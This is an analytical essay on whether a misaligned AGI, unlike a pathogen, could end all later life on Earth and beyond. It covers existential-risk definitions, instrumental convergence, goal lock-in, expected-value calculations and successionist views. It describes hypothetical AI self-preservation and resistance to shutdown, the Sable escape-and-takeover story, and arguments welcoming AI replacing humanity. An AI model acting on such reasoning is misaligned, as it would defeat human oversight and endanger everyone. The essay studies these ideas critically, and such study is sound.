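# Whether a mishandled AGI transition could end the possibility of future life, and not only human civilisation

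## What could be lost: people, life on Earth, or life anywhere

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. For more than two decades philosophers have listed very capable AI, along with nuclear war, engineered disease and asteroid strikes, among the things that could kill every human. Most of these would leave other life behind, and something intelligent might evolve again. Whether an AGI would prevent that is a separate question from whether it would kill people.

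If a pathogen killed every human and no other species, it would die out with its hosts, but chimpanzees, crows and octopuses would live on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) imagined a similar case in *Existential Risks*, a manufactured virus with a long latency and a high death rate. Earth may stay habitable for about another billion years before the expanding sun overheats it, according to the figure Bostrom (2013) used in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. That leaves time for possible re-evolution, meaning the evolution of another technologically capable species after humans are gone. Bostrom called it very far from certain, and less likely if the great apes died as well.

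A misaligned AGI, one whose goals conflict with what its makers or people generally would want, could kill every human and keep running. In Bostrom's example, people ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, leaving no Earth for anything to evolve on. A less extreme AGI could have much the same effect by remaining on Earth and using the land and energy that later life would need, or by suppressing any species that began to make tools. Like the pathogen, the AGI would kill some eight billion people, but it might also remove the chance the pathogen leaves for another tool-making species to evolve.

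### The AI terms

An AI can be misaligned without being malicious. The machine in Bostrom's example follows its instruction exactly, but nobody wanted the instruction followed if that meant doing so much harm.

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A machine might be very intelligent without being sentient, and much of the disagreement over whether AI could be a worthy heir to humanity is about this possibility.

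A mishandled AGI transition is the arrival of AGI managed so badly that nobody can undo the outcome. This can happen in three ways. People can lose control of the AGI, so that it ends up deciding what happens. People can misuse a working AGI to do something destructive. Or a small group can use AGI to hold power so firmly that no one can ever remove them, which is usually called lock-in.

"AI kills everyone" describes several different futures, because what survives depends on how it happens. If terrorists use an AGI to design a pathogen, and the AGI's computers stop running once their operators are dead, humans die out but the biosphere survives, as in the pathogen case.

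### Four losses that are easy to confuse

Damage to present civilisation, human extinction, existential catastrophe and the end of all life are different losses, but writers often switch between them without saying so.

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether those people could recover. He classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover, even though either would be horrible and could be worldwide. In *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (2020), Michael Aird borrowed a loose threshold for a global catastrophe from Bostrom and his co-editor Milan Ćirković. Ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of economic loss would qualify, but ten thousand deaths would not.

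*Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom sets the threshold for existential risk too high. His threshold excludes genocide and mass enslavement, which the chapter thinks should count because people who commit genocide intend to change the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human from the Earth. This is a forceful objection to his use of the word "existential". Bostrom granted that genocide is terminal for the people it destroys, but he classified it as local. The objection does not remove the difference between disasters whose survivors can rebuild and disasters that have no survivors.

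Many people use "existential risk" to mean the chance of human extinction, the death of the last *Homo sapiens*. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an article from the technology-ethics institute IEET, describes this as the more common usage and cites the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as an example.

Killing all life on Earth would be much harder than killing all humans, because the bacteria would have to die too. The pathogen would not come close to doing that. All life might end in another of Bostrom's scenarios, where self-replicating robots the size of bacteria feed on organic matter until they have eaten the biosphere.

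### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The term "existential risk" comes from Bostrom, whose 2002 definition covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By "intelligent" he meant capable of language, science, technology and cumulative culture. In 2013 he revised the definition so that the extinction must be "premature", since all life eventually dies out, and the lost potential must be "for desirable future development". He also sorted the failures into four classes: humanity dies out early, survives but stagnates far below the technology it could have reached, reaches that technology but uses it badly, or starts well but is ruined later.

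*The precipice* (Toby Ord, 2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and divides such catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. The destruction need not be total. Ord left the threshold vague but required that the greater part of the potential be gone and very little remain, as quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an explainer Aird wrote for the research group Convergence Analysis.

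"Humanity" in these definitions can include more than the human species. Bostrom saw no reason to think that the boundaries of the biological species match what we have reason to value. Ord used the word because humans are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, and he thought it should also cover any new beings that humans give rise to and that do the same. *Existential risks are not just about humanity* (Aird, writing as MichaelA, 2020) combined these points and proposed reading "humanity" as "humanity or its descendants".

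If the octopuses' remote descendants built cities 300 million years after the pathogen, they would be intelligent and would have originated on Earth, so Bostrom's phrase would fit them. Yet he counted every premature extinction of humanity as an existential catastrophe, while admitting that some might be "relatively benign". Aird resolved this by excluding such species, along with aliens, because they would not descend from us. He accepted the odd consequence that an existential catastrophe might turn out to be less bad than it sounds, if others later made good use of the resources, or worse, if others used them for harm.

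Aird did not think this should much change how highly people value preventing existential catastrophes. He argued that other moral agents may never appear, that nobody knows whether their actions would be good or bad on balance, and that other considerations seem to matter far more for decisions. These are reasonable grounds for setting the matter aside when choosing between preventing a catastrophe and doing something else. They are weaker when comparing two ways humanity could die out, because the main difference may be the prospects of whoever comes next.

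In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves considers how to define the term. She rejects human extinction as the definition because extinction is a disaster only if it comes early, and because belonging to the human species has no moral importance in itself. The premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth is a better definition, but it still leaves out a permanent worldwide dictatorship, which could be about as bad as extinction even if everyone stayed alive.

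Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe as a loss of potential, which can include a global dictatorship, but the definition depends on what potential means. If it means the value of the best future still possible, almost nothing reduces it. Greaves imagined a global dictatorship, sustained by advanced technology, that has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future is still possible, so potential in this sense has not fallen, even though "existential catastrophe" is meant to cover this kind of event. She proposes using expected value instead, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. If today's expected value is 100 and life under the regime is, for simplicity, given a value of zero, a 1% chance of full recovery leaves an expected value of 1, a 99% loss.

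On the definition she prefers, an event is an existential catastrophe if it makes humanity's expected value fall by a large fraction, and for good. Leaving permanence aside, an event C qualifies if

E[V] − E[V after C] > α × (E[V] − E[V after X])

where V is the value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggested 90% and allowed that 50% would be reasonable. "After" has a causal sense here. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly made itself impossible to overthrow, and its subjects find out years later. The discovery is dreadful news, but the catastrophe happened at the takeover, so she counts what an event causes and leaves out what it merely reveals.

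If X replaces C, the inequality holds as long as the future is worth more with humanity than without it (some philosophers deny that it is). The pathogen and the AGI therefore both qualify for the label, so it can't be used to rank them. Their ranking depends on how much value remains afterwards, including the value of whatever evolves next.

Greaves, however, uses "humanity" as shorthand for Earth-originating intelligent sentient life. If that phrase covers species that evolve later, then X wipes them out too and the benchmark loss grows. A pathogen that left a good chance of worthy successors evolving might then not meet the threshold. An AGI that stayed and prevented them from evolving would still meet it, unless it created something of comparable value itself.

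### Extinction without catastrophe, catastrophe without deaths

If people altered their own biology over many generations until nobody alive could have children with a human of today, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, even if these descendants lived well. Bostrom thought such a change might be very desirable, and that permanently preventing it might itself be an existential catastrophe. Greaves extended this idea to machines, arguing that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the AI has the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. She added that even replacement by an AI that feels nothing could avoid being a catastrophe if the AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

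Extinction also need not be an existential catastrophe if it comes late enough. Bostrom would call it an existential success if humanity realised most of its potential and died out only when the universe ran out of usable energy.

An existential catastrophe need not involve any deaths. Ord's examples, which Convergence Analysis collects, include a world that locks in one fundamentalist religion and a world that permanently gives up further technology. He compared the choice to parents deciding not to educate their child, who doesn't suffer immediately but loses most of their potential. People might even vote for such a world. Aird pointed out that people living in such a dystopia may never recognise it as a catastrophe.

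Bostrom's 2013 paper describes a future in which machines built without consciousness replace biological intelligence. That future is rich and capable but "in a relevant sense uninhabited". It could come about without anyone being killed, for example if the last people chose not to have children.

### Three bounds

The term "existential catastrophe" leaves open how much other life is lost along with humanity. Such catastrophes can be sorted by how far the destruction spreads. A *human-bounded catastrophe* ends humanity but leaves other life on Earth. An *Earth-bounded catastrophe* ends all life on Earth but does not spread further. An *unbounded catastrophe* spreads through space and prevents or destroys life elsewhere. Some writers have used these distinctions in calculations that estimate how much worse the wider catastrophes would be.

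Bostrom came close to the widest of these in a footnote, where he used "cosmic scope" for risks that would destroy the potential of our whole future light cone (the region that a signal leaving here at the speed of light could affect) to produce intelligent or self-aware beings. He did not explore the idea, but his 2002 paper contains a speculative example that he thought impossible on the best current physics. In it, a particle experiment shifts empty space into a lower-energy state, creating a bubble of destruction that expands at the speed of light. Even that bubble could not reach everything, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies beyond the reach of light. "Unbounded" can therefore only mean as far as the reachable universe, the region that something leaving Earth now could ever reach.

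The bounds are less precise than their definitions suggest. A disaster that killed every plant and animal but spared the bacteria would count as human-bounded, although intelligent life would have to evolve again from single cells. A permanent dictatorship falls outside the scale because it leaves people alive. Some writers call life and sentience a "flame" that different species carry, and in those terms the bounds indicate how many possible carriers a catastrophe removes.

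AGI is hard to classify because the bound on the catastrophe depends on what happens after the last person dies. If the power stations and chip factories fail without human maintenance, the AGI stops, and it has done no more lasting harm than the pathogen. If it can maintain itself and goes on to cover the planet with machinery, the catastrophe may be Earth-bounded. Bostrom presumed that a technologically mature civilisation could settle space on a large scale with self-replicating probes, and an AGI that reached that level could send them too.

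## The case that a misaligned AGI would rule out all later life

The case that a misaligned AGI would be worse than a pathogen with the same human death toll rests on five premises.

1. Most other disasters that could kill every human would leave behind species from which another technological one might evolve.
2. A misaligned AGI that killed or displaced humanity would keep running afterwards.
3. It would use the land, materials and energy that later life would need, and it would stop rivals from arising.
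4. It would expand beyond Earth and do the same elsewhere.
5. What it built would have little or no value.

If all five are true, some of the future's value survives the pathogen, but nothing comparable survives the AGI.

Bostrom allowed for the first premise in 2009, writing in a passage Aird quotes that another intelligent species might evolve "to fill the vacancy". If intelligence hardly ever evolves, the pathogen is nearly as bad as the AGI. The premise therefore depends on how likely intelligence is to re-evolve after only humans go extinct. The claims that a misaligned AGI would persist, take resources and block rivals depend on what it would do to the rest of life on Earth. An AGI that runs only in a few data centres, for example, may leave forests intact. The fourth premise depends on how far machines could travel and whether there is anyone beyond Earth for them to harm. The fifth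 is about value. If the AGI, or the machines it makes, have good lives, Earth has produced a worthy successor and the conclusion fails even if every earlier premise is true.

### Why very different goals would lead to the same behaviour

The middle three premises draw on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate steps useful. Stephen Omohundro (2008) gave an early version in *The basic AI drives*, arguing that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from alteration, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Even a robot built to play chess would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it could not win games while off.

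A system that always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips would act to prevent its own destruction, because fewer paperclips would be made without it. It would also act to prevent anyone from rewriting its goal, because the rewritten system would make fewer paperclips. It would keep acquiring steel and electricity without limit, because more of either means more paperclips. To behave this way, the system only has to predict consequences well and rank them by a single measure; it needs no fear of death or love of power.

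People are an obstacle to a misaligned AGI if they might switch it off or build a second AGI with a different goal, which would compete with it for resources such as steel. After human extinction, the same reasoning would apply to any species that evolved the ability to do either. Robert Harling made this point in a note in *X-risks to all life v. to humans* (2020), writing that an unaligned AI that caused human extinction would, it seems, also cause the extinction of any equally intelligent beings that evolved naturally.

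The AGI would have plenty of warning if another intelligent species began to evolve. Our ancestors took roughly three million years to get from stone tools to computers, and for nearly all of that time they could not have threatened a machine civilisation. Stopping a species at the stone-tool stage would take the AGI almost no effort. If it had already covered the savannah with solar panels, it might not need to intervene at all.

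Bostrom developed the idea in a 2012 paper and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. The thesis counters the hope that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be too wise to fill it with paperclips. But it shows only that such a goal is logically possible, not how likely an AGI trained by a real company would be to have it. Bostrom also cautioned that the thesis doesn't imply that a goal that respects people would be easy to install.

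Two ordinary errors could give a system the wrong goal. Developers can train it on an objective that only approximates what they want, or on data that differ from the world it will face. These errors may do little harm if the system optimises weakly. A system that searches hard for the highest score is more likely to find cases where a high score does not reflect what the developers intended.

To rule out later life, an AGI must also have a goal that extends very far into the future and that more resources would always advance. A system built to fetch one cup of coffee by noon has little use for a second planet and no reason to influence what evolves 50 million years later. It might still take precautions, since more power would make getting the coffee slightly more certain, but it would have no reason to continue them after noon. Some misaligned AGIs would have the kind of goal that rules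 out later life, but others could kill people without having one.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test whether rationality alone pushes an agent towards the behaviour Bostrom feared. He asked which choices a superintelligent agent, Sia, would be more likely to make if her desires were chosen at random. He found that she tends towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires and give her more options later, but he did not find a tendency towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. He concluded that the argument from rationality alone gives at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe".

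One objection to Gallow is that his models don't include actions like the ones at issue, such as buying a factory or guarding a power supply. Instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position to pursue a goal later, so we can't learn much about it from a single choice between outcomes of random value. His finding about later options also partly supports Bostrom's argument, because a destroyed agent has no options and one without electricity has few. But Gallow is right that how far an AGI would go depends on facts about the world, such as how easily it could take resources and who could resist, and on the goals that training actually produces.

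### Holding a goal for as long as evolution takes

Intelligent life might take hundreds of millions of years to evolve again. If an AGI left the biosphere alive and then broke down or changed its goals after ten thousand years, it would delay the next intelligent species slightly and do no lasting harm to its prospects. To keep Earth empty of rivals without destroying the biosphere, an AGI, or a line of AGIs, might have to keep to one policy for hundreds of millions of years.

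No human institution has come close to lasting millions of years. Rulers die, their heirs disagree, and later generations reinterpret the founding texts. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could remove these sources of change. They thought AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals and run institutions that competently pursue them for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

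Part of this is ordinary computing. Suppose a machine keeps three copies of a file that records its goals and compares them at regular intervals. Let p be the chance that a given bit in one copy flips between two checks, and suppose the flips are independent. A majority vote gets the bit wrong only if at least two of the three copies have flipped, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²

If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each check, the chance that a majority of three copies is wrong is about three in a trillion. With five copies, it falls to about one in a hundred thousand trillion. After each vote, the machine corrects any copy that disagrees with the majority, so errors don't build up. Storing the copies on different continents or planets makes it less likely that one fire or asteroid destroys several of them.

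A perfectly preserved file is useful only if it controls the AGI's behaviour. If the goals were stored in a component separate from the rest of the AGI's thinking, the AGI could keep learning without the risk of changing them. Today's neural networks have no such component. Any goals they have are stored in the same billions of numbers as their knowledge, and further training can change both.

An AGI built that way could store a complete copy of itself at a chosen moment, and later run that copy to judge whether newer versions still pursued the same goals. People interpreting a constitution have to guess what its drafters would have thought about a case they never imagined, but the AGI could ask the stored copy directly.

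The fact that goals can last this long doesn't show that an AGI's goals would. An AGI's goals might drift before it had such safeguards in place. It would also face its own alignment problem each time it built a smarter successor, and several AGIs with different goals might fight or bargain with one another. These possibilities make it harder to predict which goals would win. They do less to improve the octopuses' chances, because the winner would usually have the same reasons to keep control of the planet. And if the AGI had already sterilised the Earth, its later collapse wouldn't restore life.

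### When people fix their own rule

The same methods would preserve a goal that people chose, such as a small group's wish to stay in power. Dictatorships have ended because the dictator died, the heirs quarrelled, or soldiers refused to fire on a crowd. An army of obedient machines would carry out that order, and an AGI with a full record of the founders' wishes could enforce them after they died, without an heir.

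A regime like this could also stop other intelligence from arising. Harling thought any locked-in totalitarian regime would probably do so, which he took as a reason to give such regimes more weight. A regime could do this without intending to. Nobody planned to stop chimpanzees from founding cities, but they have little prospect of doing so on a planet where eight billion people already use most of the good land.

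Lock-in need not be brutal. Ord uses the term "desired dystopia" for a bad future that people want, and one version might leave room for other species. As a very speculative example, Aird imagined a humanity that decides to let nature run its course and stays on Earth permanently as its caretaker. A second intelligent species might then evolve alongside humans. Harling suggested a less deliberate failure, in which people use up so many resources that they strand themselves on Earth. Any later species would inherit a depleted planet and might be stranded too.

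This route to lock-in doesn't require misalignment. If engineers learn to make AGI reliably obedient, they remove the danger of alien goals but make permanent rule by the AGI's owners easier. The loss may be smaller, though, because people would still be alive and some of them may live well. A regime that stays on Earth would also leave the rest of the galaxy unchanged.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on an empty future

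Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold the most uncompromising version of the argument. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) tells the story of an AI called Sable, which runs on 200,000 chips in a data centre. According to The Spectator's account, Sable escapes, gathers human followers, pays criminals to work for it and eventually builds its own factories. Solar cells darken the sky until crops fail, small fusion generators copy themselves every hour, and the oceans boil as the planet heats up.

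The story of Sable isn't evidence, but it illustrates why Yudkowsky and Soares expect so little to survive. Sable's factories would kill whales and grasses as well as people. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares described very smart machines rearranging the world for weird purposes of their own, and said "we die as a side effect".

Some people hope that AIs would protect humans as conservationists protect endangered species. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the human wish to preserve nature looks like an accident of our make-up. They expect an AI to have strange and complicated desires, see no particular reason why it would share this one, and doubt that things would go well for people even if it did. But an AI with some urge to conserve nature could make an enormous difference to the chance of re-evolution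 even if it saved no humans, because intelligence might evolve again in a reserve with chimpanzees.

According to its online resources for chapter 5, the book answers the question "It's a big universe. Why wouldn't AI just leave us alone?" Yudkowsky had given one answer in 2024, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Seen from the Sun, Earth takes up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compared this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77.18 of his $170 billion, which Arnault doesn't give even though he could easily afford it.

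The comparison shows that an AI wouldn't necessarily spare Earth just because doing so would take a small share of its resources, but it doesn't show that the AI would refuse. Rich people give away far larger fractions of their wealth than that when they care even slightly about the cause, so the outcome depends on whether the AI cares at all about life on Earth. The case for total loss on Earth therefore requires that the AI be completely indifferent to that life or have a reason to clear the planet, such as preventing rivals.

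In *Losing the Future*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that the reachable universe contains at most a few billion galaxies, and they fear for everything in it. They picture a region ten thousand light years in radius, ten thousand years from now (which would mean expanding at about the speed of light). Each star there has a shell of collectors around it, and "nobody and nothing is happy about this".

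This picture depends on Yudkowsky and Soares's view of consciousness. They guess that superintelligences won't need it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, didn't need pleasure or pain to choose its moves, and rebuilding it around such feelings would not have made it more efficient. They add that people once wrongly insisted that copying a human brain neuron by neuron was the only realistic way to build AI. As researchers have learned more about thinking, they have generally found more ways to do it.

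Proponents of this case argue that if consciousness isn't needed, the main reason for it to exist in the distant future would be that something wants it to. They know of no law by which gradient descent (the method of repeated small adjustments that trains today's AI) reliably produces a mind that wants there to be happy, conscious beings. An AI that began without consciousness would probably have no reason to add it, and a conscious AI might remove its own consciousness if it served no purpose and the AI didn't value it for its own sake.

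They label all of this a guess. If forced to give a number, they would put the chance that a superintelligence ends up caring about consciousness at significantly less than 50%, and the chance that it cares about happy consciousness lower still, but they would not be shocked if it happened. That estimate still allows for, say, a 30% chance that an AI would fill the galaxies with conscious life, which would be a substantial exception to an argument that otherwise concludes that no conscious life would follow.

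However, they don't think happiness alone is enough. They think that galaxies full of tiny identical brains, each feeling the greatest possible pleasure for ever, would be a tragedy compared with a future of varied lives and people who care about one another. A hedonist who measured value by total pleasure might consider the same galaxies a great success.

*Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* says that the deaths of people now and the fate of the long-term future, including non-human minds, both matter. It says these concerns don't conflict, because backing off from superintelligence for the foreseeable future is the best policy for both.

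### Putting numbers on the difference

Harling complained that people ask how likely an event is to kill all humans when they should ask how likely it is to prevent a "grand future" for any intelligent life from Earth. He compared two disasters that each kill 99% of people. In the first, an engineered pathogen infects no other species. In the second, an asteroid 15 kilometres across also kills every other land vertebrate heavier than 25 kilograms.

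He supposed, for illustration, that the pathogen has a 1% chance of happening in the next century and the asteroid 0.01%. Anyone who counts only human extinction would give the pathogen 100 times the priority. Harling then supposed that intelligent life would fail to evolve again in 70% of cases after the pathogen and 95% of cases after the asteroid. The chance of losing the grand future altogether becomes

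pathogen: 1% × 70% = 0.7%

asteroid: 0.01% × 95% = 0.0095%

The ratio is now about 74 to 1. The pathogen still ranks first because its much higher probability far outweighs the difference in what survives.

Harling conceded, when a reader raised it, that the example is flawed as a description of extinction. The surviving one per cent of humanity would be about 78 million people, more than the population of the Roman Empire. They would know about crop rotation and could live on the supplies left behind, so they would very probably rebuild. The arithmetic is sound if the disasters kill everyone.

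Suppose that a misaligned AGI also has a 1% chance of killing everyone and that, if it does, no intelligent life ever follows. Its chance of permanently ending intelligent life is then 1%, compared with 0.7% for the pathogen, so it deserves about 1.4 times the priority. If intelligent life had a 90% chance of re-evolving after the pathogen, the AGI would deserve ten times the priority. If that chance were only 1%, the two would deserve almost equal priority.

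A later species would also have to survive its own inventions, perhaps including an AGI. If it had a 50% chance of doing so, the 30% chance that a successor appears after the pathogen would become a 15% chance that one appears and lasts. Preventing the misaligned AGI would then deserve only about 1.2 times as much priority as preventing the pathogen.

Harling was unsure how to include time. He guessed that re-evolution might take a million years after the pathogen and 100 million after the asteroid, on a planet with about 600 million habitable years left. He sketched a model, without putting numbers into it, in which each disaster adds to the time that life on Earth still needs to reach lasting safety. The loss becomes permanent if the habitable time runs out first.

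Harling's calculation treats a later species as either achieving the grand future or failing to. An author writing as Nikola, in *Not all x-risk is the same*, allowed for a later species to make worse use of the universe than humans would. The post is the source of the distinction between human-bounded, Earth-bounded and unbounded catastrophes, and it gives the value of the future as

value = (value per year) × (100 billion years − the wait before someone starts)

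where 100 billion years is how long Nikola supposed the universe would remain usable. Humans start at once and score 1 per year, for a total of 100 billion units. Another species from Earth starts after half a billion years and scores 0.7, because it would share much of our evolutionary background and might be similarly sociable. That gives 0.7 × 99.5 billion, or about 70 billion. Aliens start after 50 billion years and score 0.2, because they would resemble us less. That gives 0.2 × 50 billion, or 10 billion. After an unbounded catastrophe nobody starts, so the total is zero.

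Subtracting each figure from 100 billion gives the losses. Nikola reports the ratio of losses from human-bounded, Earth-bounded and unbounded catastrophes as 30:95:100, but the post's inputs give 30:90:100. The error barely affects the post's conclusion that the two wider kinds of catastrophe matter roughly three times as much as the human-bounded kind.

The inputs matter far more. Nikola calls the alien waiting time and the 100 billion years wild guesses, and the half-billion-year wait a rough guess from someone who doesn't know much about biology. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. Each figure is a percentage of the value a surviving humanity would have produced.

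| Change to the model | Human-bounded loss | Earth-bounded loss | Unbounded loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30 | 90 | 100 |
| Re-evolution takes 1 billion years | 31 | 90 | 100 |
| Re-evolution has only a 50% chance of happening, with aliens as the fallback | 60 | 90 | 100 |
| The later Earth species scores 1 | 0.5 | 90 | 100 |
| The later Earth species scores 0.2 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| The later Earth species scores −0.5 | 150 | 90 | 100 |
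| Aliens take 10 billion years | 30 | 82 | 100 |
| Aliens score 0.7 | 30 | 65 | 100 |
| The universe is usable for 10 billion years | 34 | 100 | 100 |
| The AGI's own civilisation scores 0.7 from the start | 30 | 90 | 30 |

Doubling the wait for another Earth species barely changes the result, because even a billion years is only 1% of the total. The chance that the species never appears matters much more, but Nikola's formula leaves it out. The formula assumes a fixed delay of half a billion years, even though Earth may have only about that long left. If a new technological species were equally likely to appear in any year, with an average wait of half a billion years, the chance of none appearing would be 30% within Harling's 600 million years and 14% within the billion years that Bostrom allowed.

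The score for the later species has the largest effect. If that species would do exactly as well as humans, the pathogen does almost no harm to the long-run future, and an unbounded catastrophe is about 200 times worse. If the score is 0.2, the loss from the pathogen is only about a fifth smaller than the unbounded loss. A negative score means that the later species would do more harm than good, perhaps by spreading suffering, so an empty universe would be better than one in which it evolved. Nobody has evidence that could settle what the score should be, and people who agreed on all the biology might still disagree about it because they value different things.

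Nikola's zero for an unbounded catastrophe depends on the assumption that whatever the AGI builds is worthless. The last row changes that assumption. If the AGI's civilisation were worth as much per year as the later Earth species, killing humanity with an AGI would reduce the value of the long-run future no more than killing it with a pathogen.

Nikola's advice to put more effort into AI also depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is to extend beyond humanity. The post puts that probability close to 1 without arguing for it. With the original inputs, and with the wider cases counted as unbounded, an AI catastrophe would be about twice as bad on average as one that killed only humans if it had a 50% chance of extending further, and about 1.2 times as bad if it had a 10% chance.

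## The case that AI could carry life on, if it is the right AI

Nikola's calculation assigned zero value to everything a misaligned AGI might build. Some people think such a future could be worth as much as a human one, or more, if the machines that replaced us could feel. On this view, other kinds of being could also have what matters about humanity, so whether it would be a tragedy for AI to replace us depends on what the AI is like.

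### The flame and its carriers

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises events and interviews about what should come after humanity. He compares sentience to a flame and humanity to one torch that carries it. In his view, a torch burning out is no great loss if it has already lit another. He fears a catastrophe in which an AI takes over but can't carry sentience on, so sentience ends with humanity.

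Faggella put this idea to an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, which the journalist Sigal Samuel described in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). He suggested that the flame may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity may not be its best carrier. He asked why AI shouldn't carry the flame if it could spread it much further and feel kinds of bliss that people can't imagine. The audience applauded loudly. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued that AI could remain a tool that helps people flourish. Faggella told Carson that he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

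Over drinks afterwards, Samuel found that the guests disagreed about how much of humanity should survive. A biologist wanted people to merge with AI and then let it direct both its evolution and ours, though he expected only a select group to survive. A researcher from a major AI company was content for nobody to survive. He reasoned that the human spirit would in some sense live on because AI had learned from human writing. But an AI could preserve what people wrote without feeling anything, as a library does.

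Samuel considers the view influential and no longer fringe. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended a private event about building a worthy successor, as did people from think tanks that shape American AI policy. However, such an event will mostly attract people who like the idea, so the guest list can't show how common the view is inside those companies.

The idea that AI could carry life on is older than today's AI. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as our "mind children". In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk didn't want digital minds to take over. By October 2026 Musk sounded closer to Page. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces a post in which he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological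 bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands control to the main system. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, although Musk hadn't said what should happen to humans.

Successionists disagree about what the successor should preserve. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement, has faith in the universe's tendency to produce ever more intelligent systems. If intelligence is what matters, a galaxy of brilliant machines that feel nothing would be a triumph, but Faggella would think it had lost what the successor was meant to preserve.

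### What would make a successor worthy

Faggella's essay *A Worthy Successor* defines a worthy successor as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly prefer that it, rather than humanity, determine the future path of life. Such a successor must be sentient and have autopoiesis, the biologists' term for a living thing's ability to produce and maintain itself. Faggella extends the term to include the ability to keep developing new powers and discovering new kinds of value. A machine with rich experiences but without this ability might be happy for a century and then break down.

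This definition depends on the judgment of whoever applies it. Two people could agree on everything an AI can do and feel, yet disagree about whether they would gladly let it take charge. The definition also doesn't include a test for sentience, so a company trying to build a worthy successor would have no way of knowing whether it had succeeded.

Guests on Faggella's podcast have proposed other standards. In the *Joscha Bach* episode, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach describes an AGI that would play "the longest games", a standard that emphasises how far ahead a successor can pursue its purposes. In the *Robin Hanson* episode, the economist Robin Hanson requires that a successor be adaptive, since a civilisation that stops adapting won't last. Emmett Shear, who co-founded the streaming company Twitch and now runs an AI alignment company, compares a good AGI to a new kind of cell in the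 tissue of life. Cells stay alive by supporting the whole body, and Shear hopes that AIs could belong to a larger community with people in the same way.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith departs furthest from the idea that AI would replace humanity. In the *Joe Carlsmith* episode, he describes the successor as a whole civilisation that has grown wiser, with AI tools helping people think more clearly and find out what is good. A machine that had killed everyone could meet both Bach's and Hanson's standards, whereas Carlsmith's successor grows out of the people already here, so nobody has to judge in advance whether a particular machine deserves to inherit the universe.

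The philosopher Émile Torres argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the word "successionism" obscures how many people want humanity to end. According to Torres, many technologists reject replacement by separate AIs but still want "posthumans" to take over from our species, and hope to become those posthumans by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres counts them as pro-extinction, along with the people who want separate AIs to replace us. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who co-edited a book on global catastrophes with Bostrom, rejects that kind of pairing. The subtitle of Ćirković (2026), *The penalty of Adams*, refers to a "false symmetry between transhumanism and antihumanism".

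The disagreement affects how we count the loss. If people chose to change gradually until they were no longer *Homo sapiens*, Bostrom and Greaves would not necessarily call it a catastrophe. But Torres is right that a plan for "humanity" to live on as uploaded minds could still leave most living people behind. And if an uploaded mind turned out not to be conscious, the person who had paid for the upload would be dead.

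### How a takeover could put the flame out

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society of economic and technological marvels with no conscious beings to enjoy them. He compared it to a Disneyland with no children.

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes one way consciousness could disappear. In its scenario, minds become software, and copies compete for work. A copy that spends time on music and friendship earns less than one that only works, which can therefore afford to make more copies of itself. Later, firms find that they can replace whole minds with separate modules for planning, arithmetic and bargaining, connected as each job requires. If consciousness depended on how those abilities fitted together in a single mind, it would disappear when firms started buying them separately, without anyone having decided to end it, and the economy might grow throughout.

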